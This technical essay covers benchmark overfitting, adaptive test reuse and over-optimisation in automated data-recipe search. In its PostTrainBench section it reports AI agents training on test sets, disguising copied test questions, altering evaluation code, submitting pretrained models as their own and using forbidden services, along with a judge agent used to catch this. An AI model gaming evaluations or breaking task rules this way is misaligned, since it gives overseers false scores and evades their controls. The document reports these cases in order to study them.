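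Even a held-out benchmark can be too similar to the target to be a good test. The team also trained models on data chosen to resemble a single benchmark, with 140 billion tokens each. Targeting WinoGrande, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to, gave the best result on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, at 75.7. But the same model scored 27.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model trained on data chosen for all ten benchmarks together scored nearly as well on LAMBADA (74.0) and much better on MMLU (48.9). An experimenter who optimised for WinoGrande and held out only LAMBADA would have seen an excellent result and missed the poor score on MMLU.

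Half of the ten single-benchmark models had a lower Core average than a model trained on unfiltered text. Going from one Noncore target benchmark to five made no difference to the Core average, but adding more after that improved it steadily. This favours DataChef, whose policy trained on 25 benchmarks from many fields. But DataChef writes each recipe for one benchmark, and Chen and colleagues report each fine-tuned model's score only on that benchmark, so the published scores would not show whether the model trained for ClimaQA, for example, became worse at mathematics.

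The Apple study also varied model size and training length together. Keeping the best 3% of the text worked best for training runs of up to about $10^{21}$ operations, and keeping 10% worked best at around $10^{22}$. According to the fitted curves, 30% would be best beyond $10^{23}$. A filter that performs best in every comparison between small models could therefore be too strict for a large one, so testing at one scale is not enough. The team tried only four levels of filtering and used only English text, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

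### Would an earlier policy have done better?

A score can be high at the end of optimisation and still be lower than it was earlier. In the earlier invented example of best-of-n sampling, the true gain fell from 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates to 1.16 with 60,000. Someone who measured only the result with 60,000 would see a large improvement over the starting point and no sign that stopping sooner would have been better.

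DataChef lacks a downstream score for the policy after its warm-up and before reinforcement learning. The comparison with Qwen3-Next and Kimi-K2 cannot replace this score, because those models only supplied the examples for the warm-up. The warmed-up policy is a different model, and its recipes might have been better or worse than the final policy's.

The same six scores would be even weaker evidence about a policy trained for longer. A policy that gained another 20 points of verifier score would be writing different recipes, so it would need new downstream tests, even with the same six tasks and verifier.

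## When does a held-out benchmark stop being a fair test?

Testing a new policy on the same six benchmarks takes less work than finding new ones, but those benchmarks may not stay independent. A benchmark's score rises more than the ability it is meant to measure when developers choose recipes by that score, when its questions get into the training data, or when a recipe teaches a model how to answer questions of that form without improving the ability itself.

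### Reporting the best of many scores

Suppose a developer tests 32 recipes on a benchmark with 30 problems. All the recipes are equally good, and each would score 30% on an unlimited supply of such problems. If the developer reports only the best score, its expected value is about

$$p + E_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.30 + 2.07 \times 0.084 \approx 0.47,$$

where $n$ is the number of problems and $E_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner appears to be 17 points better than it is. On 30 new problems, it would again score 30% on average.

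The 47% figure depends on the recipes' errors being independent. But models trained from the same base tend to solve the same easy problems and fail on the same hard ones, and an easy set of problems raises all 32 scores. If this shared luck makes up half the variance, the winner's expected score is about 42%. If all the models solve exactly the same problems, they tie, and choosing the best one doesn't inflate its score.

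The number of questions matters more than the number of recipes. This table uses the same formula, with independent errors and a true score of 30%:

| Questions | Example of that size | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2025 | 47% | 57% |
| 164 | HumanEval | 37% | 42% |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 33% | 34% |
| 50,000 | ImageNet (labelled photographs) | 30.4% | 30.7% |

DataChef's score of 66.7 on AIME does not have this problem, because the expert chose the recipe before anyone trained a model on it.

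### Learning from earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that the developer writes all the recipes before seeing any scores. If each new recipe depends on the earlier scores, the reuse is *adaptive*, and the error can grow much faster.

If someone submits 100 random lists of answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and sees only the score of each list, the best list scores about 54%. If they then reverse every list that scored below 50% and take a majority vote on each question, the combined list scores about 60%. With 400 random lists, the combined list scores about 69%, while the best single list still scores less than 55%. On new questions, all of these lists would score about 50%.

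After $k$ submissions to a benchmark of $n$ questions, the worst error in the scores generally grows roughly as $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ if the developer fixes the submissions in advance, and as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each submission can depend on the exact earlier scores. A recipe search is unlikely to approach the second rate because it cannot set a model's answers one by one, but it can still keep changes that happened to help on these particular questions.

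### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to reveal less about the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. It needs two sets of questions: an open set that developers can use freely, and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. For each model:

1. The algorithm calculates the model's score on both sets.
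2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the open score, so the developer learns only that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 62% on the open set and 61% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 62%. If a model scores 70% on the open set and 60% on the holdout, the algorithm returns a score near 60% and reduces the budget by one.

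The number of models that Thresholdout can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of detected overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But for the theorem to guarantee accuracy within 10 points with 95% confidence, over 1,000 checks and a budget of 10 detected overfits, the holdout set would need about 17 million questions. The proof covers the worst case, so the method may work well with far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover a benchmark with 30 problems or even 1,319.

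### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 10 points and a previous best of 30%, an entrant who scores 37% still sees 30%, while one who scores 43% sees 40%.

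The rule works because it reveals little. Scores lie between 0 and 100%, so with a margin of 5 points the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many models someone submits. Every other answer repeats something the entrant already knew. This limits the number of paths an adaptive search can take, and the proof treats the models on all those paths as if they were fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most of the order of

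$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about 12%, whereas $\sqrt{k}$ grows tenfold. They also attacked both kinds of leaderboard. The ordinary leaderboard rapidly became less accurate as submissions increased, but the Ladder's estimates had only a small bias.

The Ladder does not make a tiny benchmark reliable. In the example with 32 equal recipes, if the leaderboard starts at 30% and uses a 10-point margin, there is still a 94% chance that at least one recipe scores above 40% by luck. The Ladder's guarantee also applies to each entrant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same concern applies to a laboratory that runs many recipe searches against one benchmark and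 keeps the best result.

Neither method suits reinforcement learning, which needs a separate reward for every recipe. They are better suited to occasional checks on a search that gets its rewards from other data.

### How much overfitting does reuse cause in practice?

Real test sets have held up better than they would in the worst case. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's original test set, which researchers had reused for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the models with the best original scores should have lost much of their lead. They kept it, so small differences in how the new photographs were collected are a more likely cause.

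In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. The final scores use test data that competitors get no feedback on. The comparison showed little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt found the same in a detailed analysis of one Kaggle competition, where public scores generally differed from final scores by no more than sampling error would explain.

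This is good evidence about large tests and human competitors, but an automated recipe search differs in several ways. ImageNet's test has 50,000 photographs, so even the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain less than a percentage point by luck. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, whereas DataChef's policy wrote 40,000 recipes in about four and a half days. People also tend to build on each other's models, which makes their errors similar. They may distrust a change that helps for no apparent reason, whereas an automated search acts on any difference in score.

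DataChef avoids most of this risk because its reward contains no benchmark scores. Systems that measure recipes directly face more of it. PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can fine-tune small models, lets the agents check their progress as often as time allows. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that the evaluation file the agents are given scores the model on the benchmark's test set. The agents can therefore choose between versions of their model using the questions that determine the final score.

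### How test questions get into recipes

A recipe search favours data that resembles the benchmark, and the closest possible match is the benchmark itself. Public dataset collections contain many copies and adaptations of well-known tests, often under other names. Choosing only popular datasets does not reliably exclude these copies, because people download and reuse them too.

Choosing training data by a predicted score makes test-set leakage worse, because predictors can give leaked questions high scores. A copied test question with its correct answer would get the maximum score from DataChef's verifier. An influence estimate that uses the test questions as its target would also rate the copy highly, since the training example and the target would be the same. A search that measures downstream scores would tend to select leaked questions too, because memorising their answers raises the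 score. For example, a model that would otherwise score 30% on AIME has an expected score of 37% if it has memorised 3 of the 30 answers.

Checking the sources for overlap, as Chen and colleagues did, does not catch every leak. Many recipes use a language model to rewrite or invent examples, and that model may have memorised test questions from its own training, so developers should also check the finished dataset.

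The classic way to detect leaked questions is to write new ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Memorised answers are a plausible reason for the larger drops, though the comparison does not prove that a model saw particular questions.

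*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers inserted five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. They did this with four small models and compared them with models trained without the leak. Scores jumped at first, but the advantage gradually shrank as training continued on other text.

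That is less reassuring for recipes, because the model is tested right after fine-tuning on the recipe's dataset, with no further training that could make it forget. A full copy of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would make up 13% of a 10,000-example dataset like DataChef's.

### Agents that trained on the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that leakage is a practical problem. Each AI agent received a base model, a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and had to raise the model's score on the benchmark by any training method. The study covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The rules prohibited training on test questions or answers, changing the evaluation code and starting from a different model.

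Agents generally acknowledged these rules, but many broke them. An audit of the more recently tested agents raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score but also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

Rank and colleagues describe four kinds of contamination:

- **Training on the test directly.** MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code said that the purpose was to overfit.
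- **Copying questions into "synthetic" data.** Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from HumanEval into a training script and added "_custom" to the function names, leaving the problems otherwise unchanged.
- **Writing data to fit the evaluation.** Opus 4.6 studied which questions a model had failed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, and wrote training examples for those failures. Kimi K2.5 took themes and grading criteria from the files of HealthBench, the medical benchmark, and wrote data to match.
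- **Using a contaminated dataset.** Opus 4.6 trained on a public coding collection that includes problems derived from HumanEval.

Some contamination may have been accidental. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions in a section called "train", and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without identifying them as test questions. A recipe policy could easily do the same.

Agents also gamed the task in other ways. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune a model, then submitted the official, already trained version instead. In an earlier trial, the Codex agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Another agent agreed not to use an OpenAI account to generate data but used one about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

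To catch violations, Rank and colleagues used another AI agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, as a judge. It read the code from each run, looking for test data in the training set and for forbidden models. If it found either, the run received the untrained base model's score. The judge's instructions allowed agents to view test questions but not to train on them, so it is unclear whether agents could train on data they wrote after studying the model's failures. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations or flag innocent runs. One of their best-known results depends on the judge having correctly cleared a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model that scored 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version of the same model.

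This method has some independent support. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Hidden tests are still useful for detecting shortcuts that break no rule. *BAITBENCH* planted misleading shortcuts in the data of machine-learning tasks. Using a shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden test, and agents used shortcuts in 57.1% of runs.

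Liu and colleagues' system searches for recipes on PostTrainBench's tasks. It uses a fixed workflow to exclude evaluation data instead of relying on the agent to do so.

### Learning the form of the test

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not answer in the format a test requires, such as a single letter or a number after the word "ANSWER". It can therefore fail questions it can solve. Suppose a model answers in the required format 20% of the time, and 40% of those answers are correct. It scores 8%. If fine-tuning teaches it to use the format every time, without improving its reasoning, the score rises to 40%.

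Recipes are likely to produce gains like this because they aim to match the benchmark's format. DataChef's verifier and human expert both checked for this match. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score from 0.8 to 8.7 on PHYSICS and from 1.7 to 9.1 on LiveCodeBench. Because the starting scores were so low, learning how to answer may account for a large part of these gains.

PostTrainBench's results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Rank and colleagues also gave the untrained models a *few-shot* test, which includes several worked examples in the prompt and leaves out the chat formatting that base models find unfamiliar. These are averages over the four base models:

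| Benchmark | Untrained, standard test | Untrained, few-shot test | Trained by Opus 4.6, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| HealthBench (easier subset) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 |
| *Weighted average* | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 |

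Opus 4.6 appears to have tripled the average score, but changing the prompt achieves about two thirds of that gain without any training. Its remaining lead over the few-shot test comes entirely from BFCL, and it is slightly behind on the other six benchmarks combined. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the untrained models' 8.5% must partly reflect unusable answers.

The few-shot test is an imperfect measure of form, since worked examples can also show a model how to reason. On BFCL, producing a function call in exactly the right form is part of the skill the benchmark measures. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports an average of 27.9 for the best agent, far below the official models' 51.1. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

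### Separating form from ability

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the same problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean using data that prepares a model for a kind of question, even if it contains none of the test's own questions. Newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K with similar pretraining compute, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. Much of the apparent progress seems to have come from better preparation for the tests.

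A recipe developer could apply the same correction by training each model in a comparison the same amount on the benchmark's format. For example, Google's general-purpose model might do much better on BFCL after brief training on function calls, so its 67% is not a fair measure of what it could learn to do.

Other tests separate the possible causes of a gain:

| Test | Detects lucky selection? | Detects leaked questions? | Detects learning the form? |
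|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same format | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same questions, reworded or with new numbers | Partly | Often | No |
| The same questions with a different answer format | No | Partly | Yes |
| A control model trained on the format alone | No | No | Yes |

A new set of problems like GSM1k is not enough, because a model that has learned to put its final answer in the right place will benefit from that on new problems too (first row).

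If a recipe's advantage over the base model disappears when questions require a written answer instead of a letter, the model probably learned mostly how to choose letters. However, the new format may also be unfamiliar to the model. Including a few examples in the prompt reduces this problem.

For the control, the developer fine-tunes the same base model on an equal number of examples in the benchmark's format but on unrelated subjects. For ClimaQA, these could be multiple-choice questions about history or law. In an invented example, if the base model scored 15, the control 33 and the recipe's model 42, then 18 points of the 27-point gain could come from learning the format and the other 9 from the climate data. Chen and colleagues did not train such a control.

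### When the benchmark still counts as held out

After a recipe search, a benchmark can still serve as a held-out test if:

- its scores played no part in training the policy, designing the predictor, deciding when to stop or choosing the final recipe;
- the finished training data contains none of its questions, including reworded copies;
- the models in the comparison have had similar practice with its format, or a control shows how much that practice is worth.

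If the developers used a benchmark's scores to choose a training recipe, they should report how many recipes they compared and test the winner once on new questions. Each year's AIME provides a new set, though its 30 problems are still a small sample.

DataChef's six benchmarks meet the first condition only if their scores did not influence the verifier's design. Chen and colleagues measured the verifier's correlation with downstream scores on those same six tasks. They do not report changing the rubric in response, but if they did change it, the benchmarks helped shape the reward and were not fully held out.

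## How can over-optimisation be detected and limited?

To find out whether an earlier version of a policy produced better recipes than the final one, a developer has to measure downstream scores at several points during training.

### Tracking real scores during training

For a policy like DataChef's, which trained for about 313 steps, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Save the policy after the warm-up and then after roughly every 80 steps, which gives five versions.
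2. Have each version write recipes for the same tasks. Record how many scripts fail, then choose at random among those that run.
3. Grade each chosen recipe's dataset with the predictor, using a fresh sample of examples.
4. Fine-tune the same base model on each dataset and test it.
5. Plot the average downstream score against the average grade, and against the KL divergence from the first version.

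If the grade and the downstream score rise together, training is still helping. If the grade rises while the downstream score stays level, further training is wasted, and if the downstream score falls as the grade rises, the policy is over-optimising the predictor. Recording code failures separately avoids the ambiguity in DataChef's published averages, where a low grade can mean bad data or broken code. Plotting the downstream score against the grade is probably more useful than plotting it against KL divergence, since KL divergence can grow by many nats when the policy rewords its scripts without changing the data.

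Noise determines how many models this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$ points between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

recipes from each version, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores of one version's recipes.

We assume that the AIME 2025 scores of recipes from one version have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess. With one answer per problem, the model's inconsistency contributes a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so $s = \sqrt{8^2 + 5.7^2} \approx 9.8$. Detecting a 5-point drop then takes 61 recipes per version, or 305 models for all five versions. At the earlier estimate of 1.2 GPU-hours each, they would take 366 GPU-hours, about a third of what DataChef's reinforcement learning used. Averaging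 eight answers per problem reduces the requirement to 43 recipes per version. Detecting a 10-point drop would take only 16 recipes per version, even with one answer per problem.

The developer should decide which versions to compare before seeing the plot, because picking the best-looking version afterwards and comparing it with the last one will exaggerate the decline. Spreading the recipes over several tasks makes the result more general, but averaging could hide a failure on one task.

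There is a cheaper version of this experiment that needs only one policy. The developer trains models on $N$ of its recipes, sorts the recipes from lowest to highest grade, and calls their downstream scores $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The expected downstream score from picking the highest-graded of $n$ recipes is then about

$$\sum_{j=n}^{N} y_j\,\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

The fraction is the chance that recipe $j$ has the highest grade in a random group of $n$. The same 64 models, which take about 77 GPU-hours in total, therefore give a curve of downstream score against selection strength. The right-hand end of the curve is unreliable because, at $n = 32$, half the weight falls on the single highest-graded recipe. The curve also does not cover recipes that only further training would produce.

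### Checking the predictor on the policy's own recipes

The developer can also use these models to recalculate the correlation between grades and downstream scores. DataChef's 0.59 came from datasets that people had assembled, so a new figure from the policy's recipes would be much more relevant. It takes about 38 recipes to distinguish a true correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.59, and about 124 to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero.

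Selecting recipes with high grades lowers the correlation by itself, as in the earlier normal model, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the predictor has become less accurate.

It is better to check whether a given grade still corresponds to the same downstream score. Selecting recipes by their grades narrows the range of grades but does not change the average downstream score at each grade. Suppose that early recipes fit the line

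$$\text{downstream score} = 20 + 0.2 \times \text{grade}.$$

Later recipes with an average grade of 80 should then have an average downstream score of 36. If they average 31, the policy has found recipes that the predictor overrates by more than it used to. This check can detect the problem before the downstream score starts to fall, since 31 is still above the 30 that early recipes with a grade of 50 would have averaged. The line is less reliable if few early recipes had grades near 80.

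### Staying close to a trusted starting point

A KL penalty keeps the search close to a mixture or policy that the developer already trusts, as in *Olmix* and Poolside's AutoMixer.

For a recipe policy, the ideal solution has a simple form. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy writes recipe $r$ with probability

$$\pi^{*}(r) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{R(r)/\beta}.$$

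Suppose the reference policy writes a sound recipe 99% of the time, which the judge grades 0.8, and a worthless recipe 1% of the time, which the judge mistakenly grades 1.0. The optimised policy writes the worthless recipe 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.02$.

The formula uses only the grade, so it would hold back an excellent recipe that deserved its 1.0 just as much as the worthless one. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that, for reward models, the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The developer also has to choose $\beta$, and can find the best value only by comparing downstream scores.

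### Discounting uncertain predictions

The least certain predictions have the most room for lucky errors. One remedy is to rank candidates by a *lower confidence bound*,

$$\mu(r) - \kappa\,\sigma(r),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted gain, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\kappa$ the amount of caution.

Suppose a predictor estimates a gain of 8 points for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 5, and a gain of 6 points for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by predicted gain alone favours A. With $\kappa = 1$, the lower bound is the predicted gain minus one standard deviation, which is 3 for A and 5 for B, so the developer chooses B.

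B is the better choice if the predictions are raw estimates that haven't been corrected for noise. Suppose true gains across recipes average zero with a standard deviation of 3. Applying the earlier formula for regressional Goodhart gives A an expected gain of $8 \times 9/(9+25) = 2.1$ points and B one of $6 \times 9/(9+1) = 5.4$. But some predictors already make this correction. If the figures of 8 and 6 include it, A has the higher expected gain, and choosing B gives up 2 points in exchange for less risk.

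The method also depends on $\sigma$ covering the errors that matter. If a developer calculated $\sigma$ for DataChef's verifier from sampling error alone, $\sigma$ would not include the error from a style that the verifier overrates in every sample.

*Conservative surrogates* build the caution into the predictor itself. They come from offline model-based optimisation, in which someone has to choose a new design using only a fixed set of past results. The developer fits the surrogate $\hat f$ by minimising its error on the measured recipes plus an extra term:

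$$\sum_i \big(\hat f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \alpha\Big(\operatorname{avg}_{\text{found}} \hat f - \operatorname{avg}_{\text{measured}} \hat f\Big).$$

Here the "found" recipes are the ones that a search against the current surrogate proposes. The extra term lowers the predictions for those recipes and raises them for measured ones, so an untested recipe gets a high prediction only if the measurements strongly support it. Yang and colleagues' data mixing agent applies the same idea when it estimates the value of each choice.

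In the earlier rewriting example, a line fitted to recipes that rewrote up to 30% of their examples wrongly predicted that rewriting everything would work best. A flexible conservative surrogate would lower that prediction and might keep the search near 30%, for a gain of 2.1 points. The best recipe rewrote half and gained 2.5, so the search would lose only 0.4 points by being cautious. The loss would be far larger if the best recipes were all unlike the measured ones.

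### MixAtlas rewards uncertainty

It is easy to assume that any search that models uncertainty is cautious. Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, describe one that does the reverse. They searched for data mixtures for models that take both images and text, using a Gaussian process as the surrogate, and chose each new mixture to test by the highest value of

$$\mu(h) + \kappa\,\sigma(h),$$

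where $h$ is the mixture. In the example above with $\kappa = 1$, this gives A a score of 13 and B a score of 7, so A wins by more than it would without the uncertainty term.

This optimism is reasonable because the search then trains a small model on the chosen mixture. If the prediction was too high, the measurement corrects it and improves the surrogate in a region where its predictions were uncertain. MixAtlas returns the mixture with the best *measured* score among those it tried, so its optimism affects which mixtures it tests, but a wrong prediction alone cannot determine the final recipe. A system that uses predictions as final rewards, as DataChef does, has no such check and would need to subtract the uncertainty from its predictions.

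Wen and colleagues searched with 0.5-billion-parameter models, using 50 to choose the shares of five kinds of task, such as captioning and reading text in images, and 200 to choose the shares of ten kinds of image. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures. With the task mixture, Qwen2-7B averaged 50.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for equal shares and 46.5 for RegMix with the same number of small runs. The lead over RegMix was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, at 54.3 against 52.5.

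The published image-recipe results are harder to trust. Eight of the ten MixAtlas scores for Qwen2.5-7B are within 0.2 points of those for Qwen2-7B. Two different base models would rarely agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a mistake. If the figures are correct, the MixAtlas recipe beat RegMix on Qwen2.5-7B by 47.2 to 46.8. That lead comes from DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and without it RegMix would be ahead by 49.3 to 47.2.

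The comparison also can't show how much seeking out uncertainty helped. MixAtlas used a different surrogate from RegMix, chose its runs differently, and picked its final mixture by measurement rather than prediction. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

### Combining and correcting predictors

Another way to make a predictor harder to exploit is to average it with others that make different mistakes. If $k$ predictors have equally large errors with a correlation of $c$ between them, averaging reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

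$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}$$

of what it was. Take three predictors that each have a correlation of 0.59 with true quality. If their errors are independent, the correlation of the average is 0.78. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.62.

Three language models with the same rubric would probably be close to the second case, because they were trained on similar text and tend to give high scores to the same things. A language-model judge, an influence estimate and a short training run have less in common. DataChef's validation suggests that combining different kinds of predictor could help, since the older quality measures did better than the verifier on ClimaQA. But one of those measures was negatively related to performance on AIME, so weighting every predictor equally on every task could make things worse.

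A stricter rule uses the lowest of the predictors' grades, so a bad recipe gets through only if every predictor overrates it. However, one predictor can block a good recipe by wrongly giving it a low grade. Optimisation also makes any combination less reliable, because it favours recipes that benefit from mistakes the predictors share.

The developer can instead correct the predictor as the search proceeds. After each round, they train models on a few of the recipes the search has found and refit the predictor with those results included. In the earlier mixture example, one training run on the proposed mixture would have revealed the harm from leaving out books, which more runs in the original range could not have shown.

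A developer can fit a correction to a judge's grades, even though the judge itself has no fitted coefficients to update. If recipes that rewrite most of their data score 4 points lower than their grades suggest, the developer can subtract 4 points from their reward. The policy may then exploit another feature that the judge overrates, so the checks have to continue throughout the optimisation. Refitting also uses up benchmarks, because a benchmark is no longer held out once its scores have been used to correct the predictor.

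### Stopping on real scores

Early stopping limits over-optimisation without changing the predictor. The developer tracks downstream scores during training and keeps the version of the policy that scores best. Unlike a KL penalty, this uses direct evidence of when training starts to do harm.

The best score is again partly luck. With 61 recipes per version and a standard deviation of 9.8, each average has a standard error of about 1.25 points. Among five equally good versions, the winner would look about 1.5 points better than it is, so the developer should score it again on fresh recipes. Stopping slightly too early or too late often does little harm, since the curves Gao and colleagues measured are fairly flat near their peaks. A bigger problem is that a policy serving many tasks may peak at a different point on each, as happened with Gao's web filters.

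### Training models on a shortlist

Real scores are also useful after the policy has finished training. The developer can use the predictor to shortlist recipes, train a model on each shortlisted recipe and keep the best. The next table shows the gains from choosing among 32 recipes this way when the predictor has a correlation of 0.59 with true quality. Gains are in standard deviations above the average recipe.

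| Recipes trained | Gain with noise-free measurement | Gain when noise is half the variance of measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's favourite | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Its top 4 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Its top 8 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| All 32 | 2.07 | 1.46 |

Training the 8 recipes with the highest predicted scores and keeping the best one gives about 95% of the gain from training all 32, with a quarter of the compute (about 10 GPU-hours, at 1.2 GPU-hours per recipe). Training 8 recipes chosen at random would give a smaller gain, 1.42, so the predictor is still useful even though it no longer determines the final choice.

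The last column shows that when measurements are very noisy, training all 32 recipes and choosing by measured score is slightly worse than training only the top 8, because the shortlist uses both the grades and the measurements, while choosing from all 32 this way ignores the grades. A developer able to train all 32 would do better to combine the grades with the measurements.

The calculation assumes that predicted and true quality are jointly normal, and that their correlation is 0.59 among these 32 recipes. The second assumption is doubtful for a policy trained against the predictor, but measuring a shortlist limits the loss if the correlation is lower. If it were only 0.2, the recipe with the highest predicted score would gain 0.41, while the best of the top 8 would still gain 1.65 with noise-free measurement. If the predictor were useless, the top 8 would be equivalent to 8 recipes chosen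 at random.

A human expert chose DataChef's "Oracle" recipes by reading a similar shortlist of 8. Training a model on each of the 8 would have replaced that judgement with measurements. The winner would then have needed retesting on new questions, because luck inflates the best of several scores.

### One real run per step

Liu and colleagues apply several of these ideas together in a system called Structured Recipe Optimization. An AI agent first builds a menu of choices for data sources, ways of processing them, the mix of subjects and the training settings. Each round then has four steps:

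1. A language model proposes several recipes from the menu, after reading a summary of earlier results.
2. Surrogates predict each proposal's average score in mathematics, coding and science. There is a separate random forest for each domain, made of 24 small decision trees.
3. The system chooses one proposal, trains a model on it and measures its scores.
4. The results go into the history, and the system fits the forests again.

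The choice in step 3 uses *expected hypervolume improvement*, which estimates how much a recipe would extend the best combinations of scores found so far. Only improvements count, so it tends to favour recipes whose predicted scores are uncertain, as MixAtlas does. For example, suppose the best score so far in a single domain is 40. If every tree predicts 38 for one recipe, its expected improvement is zero. If half the trees predict 30 for another recipe and half predict 46, the average is also 38, but the expected improvement is 3.

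The baselines were two systems in which AI agents design the training more freely. They had the same base models, agents and time limit of 20 hours on one GPU. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Base model and agent | Models trained | Score during search | Final score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
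| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 | 8 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 40.8 |

BFCL, which tests calling software functions, accounts for 15.5 of the 25.7 points in the largest gap, 41.1 against 15.4. The structured system's model scored 93 on it and the baseline's scored 0. Much of this difference may reflect learning the required format. The lead of 53.8 to 40.8 is broader, with better results on five of the six benchmarks. The lead of 0.2 points in the second row is well within the noise.

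The final test reused the questions that had guided the search. These made up half of every benchmark except HealthBench, where they were 50 of 245. The overlap hides some of the overfitting, because luck on the searched questions still counts in the final average. If the score falls by 0.8 points when the other half of a benchmark is added, the models must have done about 1.6 points worse on the new questions than on the searched ones. Averaged over the four runs, the difference between searched and new questions is roughly 0.4 points. That is small compared with the two large leads, but twice the lead in the second row.

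The baselines also trained and tested real models, so these results don't show what the surrogates contributed. A better test replaced the surrogates with the language model's own confidence in its proposals. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, this lowered the average from 45.3 to 41.1 for the smaller base model and from 53.8 to 51.9 for the larger one. Removing the structured menu and its fixed workflow lowered the averages more, to 34.5 and 40.3. Each figure comes from a single search, so the 1.9-point difference in particular could be due to chance.

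There was little opportunity for errors in the surrogates to affect the search. The search uses the surrogates to choose recipes only after five have results, so they guided at most three choices in the shortest search. Each chosen recipe was then measured, so a bad prediction could waste one training run but could not give a recipe a lasting advantage.

### SEAL: reinforcement learning with measured rewards

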